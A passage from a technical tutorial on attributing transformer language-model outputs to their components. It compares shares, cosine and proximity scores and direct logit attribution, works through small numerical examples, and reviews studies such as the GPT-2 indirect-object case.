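In the comparison with regression, the coordinates of the vector correspond to the observations. The dot product gives every coordinate the same weight, just as a regression usually does with observations. Equal weighting needs a justification for the coordinates of a residual stream, because rescaling one coordinate changes the shares.

If the first coordinate of every vector in the example doubles, the terms become (2, 0), (6, 1) and (−2, 3), and their sum is (6, 4):

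| Term | Share before | Share after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, i | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Attention, h | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Feed-forward, f | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The feed-forward term has gone from more than a third of the vector to nothing. Writing the share out coordinate by coordinate shows how this happens. As long as no coordinate of $e$ is zero,

$$\mathrm{share}(t) = \sum_k w_k \frac{t_k}{e_k} \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{e_k^2}{e \cdot e}$$

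The fraction $t_k / e_k$ is the part of coordinate $k$ that the term supplies. The share is the average of these fractions, weighted by the squares of the coordinates of $e$. The feed-forward term supplies minus one third of the first coordinate and three quarters of the second. Doubling the first coordinate of both $t$ and $e$ leaves the fractions unchanged but raises the first one's weight from 0.36 to 0.69. The weighted fractions then cancel, and the share is zero.

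**Normalization gains.** The learned gains in RMSNorm rescale coordinates in this way. Suppose the final normalization has gains of 2 and 1. It divides (3, 4) by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8), and the gains turn this into (1.2, 0.8). A token with the unembedding vector (1, 1) then has a logit of 2. We could instead remove the gains and change the token's vector to (2, 1). Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is also 2, and the same change to every token's vector would preserve all the logits. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, folds gains into the next weight matrix in this way. Both versions of the model give the same output for every prompt, but $f$'s share of the vector that the unembedding matrix receives is 0 with the gains and 0.36 without them.

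Rotating the coordinates does not cause this problem, because rotation preserves lengths and angles, and therefore shares. *SliceGPT* relies on being able to rotate the stream in models with RMSNorm and adjust the weight matrices to match without changing the output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that LayerNorm models need a conversion first because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

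In models that normalize before each sub-layer, one reason to compute shares before applying the final gains is that RMSNorm itself computes the plain squared length of the stream vector, which weights every coordinate equally. No comparable computation follows the gains. This choice is not available in the same way for BERT, because the terms that Mickus and colleagues score already include the gains.

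The same question arises in research on how models represent concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) observes that the claim that models represent concepts as directions does not require any particular dot product. Some of the evidence for the claim, however, depends on a measure of length and angle. For example, ranking directions by how much variance they explain requires a measure of length, but subtracting one group's average vector from another's does not. As an alternative to the ordinary dot product, Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that later work weakened the evidence for it, because even random concepts are nearly at right angles in spaces with many dimensions.

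The weights $w_k$ depend on squared coordinates, so a single very large coordinate can determine every share at a position. If the first coordinate in the example were 100 times larger, the shares of $i$, $h$ and $f$ would be 0.33, 1.00 and −0.33, which are almost exactly each term's fraction of that coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the cosine similarity of vectors at randomly chosen tokens in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, and found that between one and five of the 768 coordinates dominated the result. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 percent of the average similarity. After they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the old ones. When they set single coordinates to zero, the coordinates that dominated similarity did not have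 a dominant effect on the models' predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

The problem persists in newer models. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents negation in each of four languages by averaging the difference between a model's stream vectors for negated sentences and for the same sentences without the negation. In the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, one coordinate of the direction was more than 2,000 times larger than the median and accounted for 84 to 93 percent of the direction's squared length. The cosine similarity between the languages' directions averaged about 0.96, but fell to 0.64 in the smaller model and 0.67 in the larger one when that coordinate was set to zero.

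The large coordinate made almost no difference to what the direction did. Adding the direction to the stream makes these models insert a negation when they translate, and subtracting it makes them drop one. When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the large coordinate and restored the direction's length, the success rate of these interventions changed by about half a percentage point on average. How much of the squared length one coordinate holds depends on the model family. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested, the largest coordinate never held more than 3.8 percent.

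Both studies compare vectors from different tokens or languages, while a share compares a term with a sum that contains it. The arithmetic still applies because the weights depend only on $e$. If one coordinate accounts for 90 percent of the squared length of $e$, it has 90 percent of the weight in every share at that position.

Designers may not be able to remove these coordinates easily. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The same kind of outlier formed again inside that channel, in a fixed coordinate at the start token. The study presents this as evidence that the outliers have a function. If they do, deleting them from the analysis would also distort it.

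Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. After this change, cosine similarities matched human judgments of word similarity more closely. An analyst can standardize the coordinates before computing shares, as long as the subtracted average is included as a separate term so that the shares still sum to 1. A simpler check is to find the largest weights $w_k$ and recompute the shares without those coordinates. The new shares also sum to 1, and a large difference from the old ones means the result depended on a few coordinates.

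### Length, cosine and proximity

The share combines length and direction in one number, and other scores treat them differently. *Why bother with geometry?*, the study of translation models by Mickus and Vázquez, reports the length ratio and the cosine separately. Its reason for leaving the share out was simplicity, and a footnote points out that the share is the product of the other two. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, use a proximity score based on distance. They built it to score input tokens, but it works for any sum of vectors. The last column of the table shows how each score for $f$ changes when the first coordinate doubles:

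| Score | i | h | f | Total | f after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Length ratio | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.46 | 0.50 |
| Cosine | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Proximity | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The length ratio does not distinguish $h$ from $f$, and it would not change if either vector were reversed. Cosine ignores length, so the embedding has a slightly higher cosine than the feed-forward term even though it is less than a third as long.

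Reporting the two separately preserves information that the share loses. A share of 0.36 could come from a fairly long vector at a wide angle, like $f$, or from a shorter one that points exactly along $e$. However, neither number is very stable across models. Mickus and Vázquez trained three Russian-to-English models that differed only in their random starting point. The strength of the correlation between changes in the bias term's cosine and changes in translation quality ranged from 0.095 to 0.413 across the three.

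The proximity score starts from the distance between the term and the whole vector. It uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, which the formula writes as $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$:

$$\mathrm{prox}(t) = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert e \rVert_1 - \lVert e - t \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_u \max\left(0,\ \lVert e \rVert_1 - \lVert e - u \rVert_1\right)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the terms. In the example, $\lVert e \rVert_1$ is 7, and the distances from $e$ to $i$, $h$ and $f$ are 6, 3 and 5. Subtracting each distance from 7 gives 1, 4 and 2, so the scores are 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

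An earlier method by Kobayashi and colleagues relied on vector length alone, and Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for not doing so. First, each output is a sum of vectors that point in many different directions, especially in the early layers, so their direction matters. Second, Euclidean length squares each coordinate, which gives very large coordinates too much weight, while Manhattan distance does not square them.

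Avoiding squares makes the score less sensitive to scale, but not independent of it. When the first coordinate doubles, the proximity of $f$ falls from 0.29 to 0.10, a smaller drop than the share's. When that coordinate is 100 times larger, the proximity scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so a single coordinate again determines the result.

The proximity score also has problems that the share does not. It sets negative values to zero, so a term that strongly opposes the vector scores about the same as one that barely affects it. It also depends on how terms are grouped. Merging $i$ and $h$ into one term raises the score of $f$ from 2/7 to 2/5, even though $f$ and $e$ have not changed. The score can also be undefined when terms overshoot. If the terms are (6, 8) and (−3, −4), their distances from $e$ are 7 and 14, so both numerators are zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The shares,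 2 and −1, are unusual but correctly show that one term partly undoes the other.

The share is better than the length ratio or cosine for dividing a vector among its sub-layers, because the shares always sum to 1 and merging terms does not change the other terms' shares. The length ratio and cosine are useful alongside it because they distinguish a long, weakly aligned term from a short, closely aligned one with the same share.

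### The stream before, the stream after and the final vector

Each of these scores also depends on the vector to which the analyst compares the term. Suppose the three terms in the example come from a single layer. The stream is (1, 0) before attention, (4, 1) between attention and feed-forward, and (3, 4) at the end of the layer. Suppose also that a later sub-layer adds (−6, 0), so that the final vector is (−3, 4). Dividing each dot product by the squared length of the reference gives

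| Reference vector | Score of h | Score of f |
|---|---|---|
| Stream just before the sub-layer | 3.00 | −0.06 |
| Stream just after the sub-layer | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Final vector | −0.20 | 0.60 |

Only the scores in the last two rows are shares. The first row compares a sub-layer's output with the stream before it, which does not contain that output, so its scores measure how the output changes the existing stream.

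*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares each sub-layer output in Llama 3.1 70B with the stream before that sub-layer, measuring their length ratio and the cosine between them. If the model's features are at right angles to one another, a cosine of zero means that the sub-layer is writing a new feature, a negative cosine means that it is erasing an existing one, and a positive cosine means that it is strengthening an existing one. By this reading, $f$ is almost entirely new, since its cosine with (4, 1) is −0.08.

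Csordás and colleagues point out two limits to this reading. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles to each other. And if a sub-layer both erases an old feature and writes a new one, the cosine does not reveal the new one.

Taking the stream after the sub-layer builds a positive amount into the score. If $b$ is the stream before the sub-layer, the stream after it is $b + t$, and

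$$t \cdot (b + t) = t \cdot b + t \cdot t$$

The extra $t \cdot t$ is the output's dot product with itself. For $f$ it is 10, which raises the score from −1 to 9. Even an output orthogonal to the existing stream ($t \cdot b = 0$) has a positive share, $t \cdot t / (b \cdot b + t \cdot t)$. This share correctly describes the new vector, which contains the output, but it is not evidence that the sub-layer's output aligns with those of earlier sub-layers.

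Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use the proximity score with this second reference to decide when a model should decline to answer a question. They treat a feed-forward output close to the stream just after it as one sign that stored knowledge shaped the answer, and combine it with measures of how far the stream has turned and in which direction. Their formula compares the output with only one other term, the stream before the sub-layer, so $f$ scores 2/5, as it does after $i$ and $h$ merge.

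For next-token prediction, the natural reference is the final vector. But later sub-layers help set its direction, so they can change an earlier sub-layer's score. In the example, the share of $h$ in the stream at the end of the first layer is 0.52. After the later sub-layer adds (−6, 0), the share of $h$ in the final vector is −0.20, although $h$ is still (3, 1).

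## Scoring each term against an output direction

Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of each term with an output direction, whereas shares use the whole vector as the reference. The model computes a logit in the same way, by taking the dot product of the whole vector with an output direction.

Take the terms $i$ = (1, 0), $h$ = (3, 1) and $f$ = (−1, 3) again, which sum to $e$ = (3, 4). Let the output direction be $d$ = (1, −1), the unembedding vector of token A minus that of token B. Leaving out the final normalization for now,

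$$e \cdot d = i \cdot d + h \cdot d + f \cdot d = 1 + 2 - 4 = -1$$

The total is negative, so the model prefers B. The embedding and the attention term both favor A, but the feed-forward term outweighs them.

The feed-forward term has a share of 0.36 in $e$, but it lowers A's logit relative to B's. If the analyst reverses the direction and scores B against A, the same term becomes the largest positive contributor. A claim that a sub-layer "contributed a third" is therefore incomplete unless the reference vector or direction is specified.

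In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used a score of this kind, which they called the "logit effect". They multiplied an attention head's output by the unembedding matrix and took the entry for the next token in the text. They used it on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel to examine induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

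The word "direct" marks a limit. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, leaves out normalization and writes the logits as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, a + W_U\, R(a)$$

where $a$ is one head's output, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(a)$ stands for the later computation. Direct logit attribution scores only $W_U\,a$. Whatever the head changes in later sub-layers falls into the other part, mixed with everything those sub-layers would have added anyway.

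One advantage of scores against an output direction over shares is that they do not change when the final normalization's gains are moved into the unembedding matrix. That move leaves the model's outputs the same, but it changed the share of $f$ from 0 to 0.36. With gains of 2 and 1 and a token vector of (1, 1), $f$ becomes (−0.4, 0.6) after normalization and scores 0.2. After the move, $f$ becomes (−0.2, 0.6), the token vector becomes (2, 1), and the score is still 0.2.

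### One token's logit or the difference between two

An analyst could score terms against a single token's vector instead of a difference. Suppose A has the unembedding vector (2, 1) and B has (1, 2), and the final normalization divides everything by 5, the length of $e$:

| Term | Logit of A | Logit of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, i | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention, h | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
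| Feed-forward, f | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

The feed-forward term raises A's logit by 0.2 and B's by 1.0. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so the term makes A less likely relative to B, even though it raises A's logit.

Single-token scores can change sign without changing the model's behavior. Subtracting (1, 1) from both unembedding vectors leaves (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Both logits fall by 1.4, so if A and B are the whole vocabulary, A still has a probability of 45 percent. Yet the feed-forward term's score for A drops from 0.2 to −0.2, while its score for A minus B stays at −0.8.

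The difference between two logits is also the log-odds of the two tokens. With $z$ for the normalized final vector, $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the unembedding vectors, and $C$ for the logarithm of the softmax denominator,

$$\log P(A) - \log P(B) = (z \cdot u_A - C) - (z \cdot u_B - C) = z \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare open models with closed ones. A closed model's interface may return log-probabilities for a few likely tokens. The logits can't be recovered from these, because $C$ depends on the whole vocabulary, but subtracting one log-probability from another cancels $C$ and leaves the difference between the two logits.

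The result depends on the comparison token. A term equal to (1, 1) would raise the logits of A and B by the same amount and score zero, even if it were the reason both tokens were likely.

The identity also applies only to comparisons between two individual tokens. Chlenski and colleagues asked models true-or-false questions, and a model can write "true" with or without capitals or a leading space. They summed the probabilities of nine variants of each answer. The logarithm of such a sum is not a single dot product, so they switched to single-token answers when they analyzed the models layer by layer.

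Percentages of the total can also mislead. The total in the table is −0.2, so dividing the scores by it reverses their signs, giving −1 for the embedding, −2 for attention and 4 for the feed-forward term. Shares avoid this problem because their denominator is a squared length, which is positive for any nonzero vector. A logit difference is close to zero when the model gives the two tokens similar probabilities, so it is safer to report its parts in logits.

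### Three ways to handle the final normalization

The scores in the table use a frozen scale of 5, the length of the complete vector. There are two other reasonable ways to treat the scale.

One method is to remove a term from the final sum and normalize what remains. Without $h$, the sum is (0, 3), which normalizes to (0, 1) and gives a logit difference of −1. The actual difference is −0.2, so removing $h$ lowers it by 0.8, twice the frozen-scale score. This 0.8 is the direct effect of $h$, because the analyst changes only the final sum and leaves every later sub-layer's output unchanged.

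The other option is to use the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference changes when the vector changes slightly. Here the gradient is (0.224, −0.168), and its dot product with $h$ is 0.504.

| Term | Frozen scale | Gradient times term | Removed from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, i | 0.20 | 0.224 | 0.25 |
| Attention, h | 0.40 | 0.504 | 0.80 |
| Feed-forward, f | −0.80 | −0.728 | −0.93 |
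| Sum | −0.20 | 0.000 | 0.12 |

Only the frozen-scale scores add up to the actual logit difference of −0.2.

To see where the other two come from, write $s$ for the length of $e$, $e'$ for what is left of $e$ without the term $t$, and $s'$ for the length of $e'$. Removing $t$ lowers the logit difference by

$$\frac{e \cdot d}{s} - \frac{e' \cdot d}{s'} = \frac{t \cdot d}{s} + (e' \cdot d)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

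The first part on the right is the frozen-scale score. The second arises because removing $h$ changes the number the model divides the remaining vector by. That vector has a dot product of −3 with $d$, so dividing by 3 instead of 5 turns −0.6 into −1, which accounts for the additional 0.4.

The gradient corresponds to removing a tiny fraction of the term. Taking away 1 percent of $h$ lowers the logit difference by about 0.0051, which is close to 1 percent of 0.504. The vector gets shorter as more of $h$ goes, so each further percent has a larger effect, and removing all of $h$ costs 0.8 instead of 0.504. For any term, the gradient score works out to

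$$\frac{t \cdot d}{s} - \mathrm{share}(t)\, \frac{e \cdot d}{s}$$

The corrected score is the frozen-scale score minus the term's share of the vector times the whole logit difference. For $h$ it is 0.4 − 0.52 × (−0.2) = 0.504. The correction is largest when the term makes up much of the vector and the logit difference is large in magnitude. If the logit difference were 5, the score of a term with a share of 0.3 would fall by 1.5.

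The formula also explains why the gradient scores sum to zero. The frozen-scale scores add up to the logit difference, and because the shares add up to 1, the two totals cancel. Geometrically, normalization discards the vector's length, so the gradient has no component along the vector. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) states this result for any final normalization that ignores length.

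Researchers who explain predictions with gradients ran into the same problem. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, studied scores that multiply each input number by its gradient, and worked out how much of their total survives LayerNorm. Implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance $V$ to avoid dividing by zero, and the surviving fraction is

$$1 - \frac{V}{\epsilon + V}$$

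With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains. Ali and colleagues restored the total by treating LayerNorm's denominator and the attention weights as constants when they computed the gradient. Holding the denominator constant is the same as freezing the scale. The resulting scores beat existing explanation methods on most of their tasks.

*Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the gradient through LayerNorm as the output direction with its component along the vector removed, divided by the vector's length. It argues that this removal barely changes the output direction's length, so dividing by the vector's length alone is a good approximation. That is reasonable for the direction but not for the sum of the scores. In the example, the removal shortens $d$ by only 1 percent, from 1.414 to 1.400, but it changes the sum from −0.2 to 0 because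 the entire sum came from the removed component.

The frozen scale is the right choice for dividing up a logit difference that the model has already computed. An analyst should renormalize to estimate what the final step would have produced without a term. The gradient is suited to small changes.

### How much the frozen scale matters in real models

In a real model, each head adds only a small part of the final vector, so one might expect the choice to make little difference. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They ran it on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and scored every attention head on the logit of the correct next token, in two ways:

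$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\, W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r - c)\, W_U \qquad\qquad \mathrm{DLA}(c) = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)\, W_U$$

Here $r$ is the stream after the last layer, $c$ is the head's output, and LN is the final LayerNorm. The direct effect (DE) recomputes the LayerNorm scale without the head, while direct logit attribution (DLA) uses the recorded scale. Baroni and colleagues measured error as the average absolute difference between DE and DLA, divided by the average absolute DE.

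The error was 49 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 66), which is large for a shortcut that researchers use routinely. This error does not involve any change in later sub-layers.

Baroni and colleagues also built a version of GPT-2 Small without normalization. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement so that it could adjust. Further training alone could have changed the result, so they also trained a copy that kept its LayerNorms:

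| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error of direct logit attribution |
|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% |
| Trained further, normalization kept | 57.85% |
| Trained further, normalization removed | 0.00% |

The result is zero because removing a head cannot change a constant divisor, so the two formulas become the same. The more informative result is that the model still worked. Its loss on filtered text from The Pile, a large public collection, rose from 2.79 to 2.88. An analyst can therefore study a close variant of GPT-2 in which the frozen scale introduces no error, although its internals are not identical to the original's.

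The 49 percent applies to single-token logits, and part of such an error can come from an offset that all tokens share. In the example with A and B, the frozen-scale score of $h$ for A alone is 1.4, while removing $h$ lowers A's logit by 1.0. Subtracting (1, 1) from both unembedding vectors changes both numbers to 0.6, so the error falls from 0.4 to zero, although the model's probabilities stay the same. For the difference between A and B, the error is 0.4 in both versions. We therefore cannot infer the error in a logit difference from errors in single logits, or vice versa.

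**Terms that act through the scale.** Some components mainly change the length of the final vector, and scores computed with a frozen scale omit this effect. Suppose one more sub-layer adds (5, 5) to $e$. This vector is at right angles to $d$, so direct logit attribution gives the sub-layer a score of zero. But the sum is now (8, 9), with a length of 12.04, so the logit difference shrinks from −0.20 to −0.08 and the model becomes less certain.

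GPT-2 has neurons of this kind, called confidence neurons, in its last feed-forward sub-layer. They have large output weights and affect all logits about equally. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of them at their average values in GPT-2 Medium, the original model's predictions got worse, but fixing the same neurons in the version without normalization had no effect. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the confidence neurons explains only part of this overconfidence.

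**Length, angle and rescaling.** Work on newer models separates the same effects. For any change in the normalized final vector, from $z$ to $z'$, Chlenski and colleagues write the change in log-odds as

$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert \cos(\Delta z, d)$$

where $\Delta z = z - z'$. Removing $h$ moves the normalized vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), so $\Delta z$ is (0.6, −0.2). Its length is 0.63, the length of $d$ is 1.41 and the cosine is 0.89, which multiply to 0.8. They then split $\Delta z$ into the change at the old scale and the change due to rescaling. For $h$, these are (0.6, 0.2) and (0, −0.4), and each adds 0.4 to the total.

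They applied this to open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models by deleting one sentence at a time from true-or-false prompts and rerunning the model. Rescaling was a minor and fairly unsystematic factor. The part due to rescaling was between 6.0 and 16.2 percent as large as the part at the old scale, and it worked against that part in about half of cases.

Most changes had little effect on the answer because they were nearly perpendicular to the output direction, with cosines rarely above 0.4. Between pairs of open models, the median squared correlation was 0.84 for the distance a deletion moved the final vector, but only 0.20 for the angle.

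These percentages are compatible with the 49 percent for GPT-2's heads, because the two experiments differ in nearly every respect. Deleting a sentence changes many sub-layers at once, while Baroni and colleagues removed one head's output from the final sum. Chlenski and colleagues also measured log-odds, which cancel any offset common to all tokens. Their results do not provide a comparable measurement for single sub-layers in the newer models.

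### A worked case in GPT-2

The best-known use of an output direction at a final token position is in *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The last position is the second "to", and the natural output direction is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John".

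Across 100,000 such prompts, the average logit difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model ranked the right name above the other in 99.3 percent of the prompts.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues first used an intervention called path patching. They ran the model on the original prompt but replaced one head's output, along its path to the logits, with the output the same head produced for a prompt with three unrelated names. This path excluded later attention heads but included later feed-forward sub-layers, so the effect they measured is somewhat broader than the direct effect defined above.

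Only a few heads had a large effect on the logit difference. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both numbered from zero) sharply lowered it, and replacing 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

To help explain what these heads do, Wang and colleagues then plotted each of the three positive heads' attention to a name against the dot product of the head's output with that name's unembedding vector. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 examples, so the more a head attended to "Mary", the more its output tended to point toward "Mary". On average, these heads gave the indirect object an attention weight of 0.59.

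This pattern suggested that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues took the vectors at name positions after the first feed-forward sub-layer, multiplied them by each head's matrix, and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called these three heads Name Mover Heads.

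The two negative heads also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the training loss when the model is wrong. A negative score therefore does not necessarily mean that a component is malfunctioning.

The dot products in this study left out the scale of the final LayerNorm. According to a footnote, more complicated treatments gave similar correlations and plots. Leaving out the scale can change the order of the heads only across prompts, because each prompt has its own scale, shared by all its heads.

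The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of what earlier heads have written. These earlier heads affect the answer mainly by changing the Name Movers' attention weights. Direct logit attribution is good at finding the components that write the answer, but it shows little about how the model arrived at it. Wang and colleagues had to intervene in the model and rerun it to find the earlier heads.

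### Early layers and other positions

At the last position, any sub-layer's output can be scored against an output direction, whatever the sub-layer's depth, because every output stays in the final sum. The score is harder to interpret for early sub-layers. An early sub-layer may write a vector that serves mainly as input to later sub-layers, so its dot product with the output direction may be incidental. A later sub-layer may also cancel the early sub-layer's contribution.

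A related method, the logit lens, applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the whole stream after an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. Elhage and colleagues noted that the lens relies on the same linear structure, but preferred to multiply out the separate terms because they did not regard the stream as the fundamental object. The lens also assumes that the stream at that depth already represents tokens in a form the unembedding matrix can decode.

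Chlenski and colleagues tested how far this holds in four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B by measuring the KL divergence between the lens's predictions at each layer and the model's final predictions. In all five models, the divergence fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers.

The first reading was also uninformative, because the embedding at the last position of a chat prompt belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Its dot product with "true" minus "false" was substantial in all five models but did not depend on the question. The expected separation between questions whose answer is "true" and those whose answer is "false" appeared almost entirely in the second half of the layers.

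Their sentence-deletion results suggest why. Deleting a sentence changed the normalized vector at the last position within roughly the first tenth of the layers, and the size of that change then stayed about the same. The effect along the output direction was about 0.05 to 0.1 for the first half of the depth and grew 10 to 100 times over the last 30 percent of the layers. Early layers already carried information about the deleted sentence, but in directions that have little to do with the final choice of words, so a low score in those layers is weak evidence that a sub-layer was irrelevant.

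A score at a position before the last one measures support for a different prediction from the one at the end of the prompt. In "the keys to the cabinet", the model uses the vector at "keys" to predict the word right after "keys". Scoring a feed-forward output at that position against "are" minus "is" therefore measures support for "keys are" over "keys is".

In the invented model, "keys" affects the last position only through the vector (0, 3), which the attention head adds there. The dot product of this vector with (0, 2), the direction for "are" minus "is", is 6, which contributes to the final choice. The dot product of the vector at "keys" with (0, 2) could be positive, negative or zero without changing that result. To score outputs at earlier positions, an analyst has to follow them through the heads that carry them forward.

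### Another procedure with the same name

Some papers use "direct logit attribution" for a procedure that involves no dot product. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) apply the name to replacing one component's output, rerunning the model and measuring the change in the logit. They studied a transformer that takes in numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. They ranked the components by this change, then replaced the outputs of all of them and restored the original outputs in order of rank.

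Restoring the first 50 components in the ranking brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components to recover its performance. Van Breda and Acar conclude that direct logit attribution mainly picks up correlations. Their experiment is evidence against ranking components by individual removal, at least in this model, but it does not test the dot-product score. The components they replaced are in the model's encoder, which processes the data, while a separate decoder generates the formula. An encoder output reaches the logits only through the decoder's attention, so it is not a term in the final sum and has no direct dot-product score.

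## Splitting the scores by source token, head and neuron

A high score for an attention sub-layer doesn't show which heads and prompt positions its output came from. In the invented model, one head carried the plural from one word to "cabinet", so the score didn't need to be split. But Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and for a 500-token prompt they add more than half a million weighted vectors to the residual stream at the last position.

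### Splitting an attention output into value vectors

Each head's output is already a sum over source positions, weighted by the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Write $\tilde v_j = x_j W_{OV}$ for the vector that the head takes from position $j$, called its value vector. The dot product with any reference $r$ then splits in the same way:

$$\Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\Big) \cdot r = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(\tilde v_j \cdot r)$$

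The split is exact as long as the attention weights are the ones from the recorded run.

Take the attention term $h$ = (3, 1) from the earlier example, where the whole vector $e$ is (3, 4) and the output direction for token A minus token B is (1, −1). Suppose a single head produced $h$ from three positions:

| Source position | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Share of e | Score for A minus B |
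|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | −0.072 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | (10, 2) | (3, 0.6) | 0.456 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (6, 4) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.136 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (3, 1) | 0.520 | 2.0 |

Position 1 gets most of the attention, but its vector is short and points away from both references. Nearly all of the score comes from position 2.

Mickus and colleagues also write BERT's attention term as a sum over layers, heads and source positions. An analyst can add up the pieces by head, position or both.

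Finer pieces are not always more informative. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's recorded vectors to identify the relation between two entities in a text, such as parent and child. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 91.1 percent with the separate outputs of the heads and 86.8 percent with the unsplit attention state. It fell to 64.6 percent when the classifiers used only what each head took from the last token of the first-mentioned entity.

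### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone apply the share formula to these weighted value vectors, with the attention output $o_i$ as the whole. They call the result a contribution weight, and it has three factors:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j \cdot o_i}{o_i \cdot o_i} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

For the three positions above, the factors are

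| Source position | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | −0.95 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.22 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.28 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The output $o_i$ can be that of one head or of the whole attention sub-layer. If it is that of the whole sub-layer, the contribution weights sum to 1 across all heads and positions, so source tokens receive little weight through a head that adds little to the sub-layer's output. A high contribution weight means that a token contributed substantially to the attention output in that layer, but not necessarily to the final vector.

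To see which factor matters most, Cunningham and Muça Cirone predicted contribution weights in Llama 3.1 8B from one or two factors at a time. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45 percent of the variance. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58 percent, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83 percent. All three factors together would explain all the variance by definition, so these figures show how much is missed when factors are left out, not whether contribution weights are the right measure.

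**The removal tests.** For that, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by four measures and removed them from the model. The three rivals to contribution weights were

- the attention weight alone,
- the attention weight times the length of the value vector,
- the same product divided by the length of the sub-layer's output.

One test averages each token's score over all later positions, separately for every head and layer, and ranks the tokens by these averages. It then sets the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measures the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. If the ranking is good, this rise should be large, and it should be small when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed instead.

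Both tests used Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Contribution weights did best in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate, and attention weights alone did worst. Adding length helped, and adding the cosine helped most.

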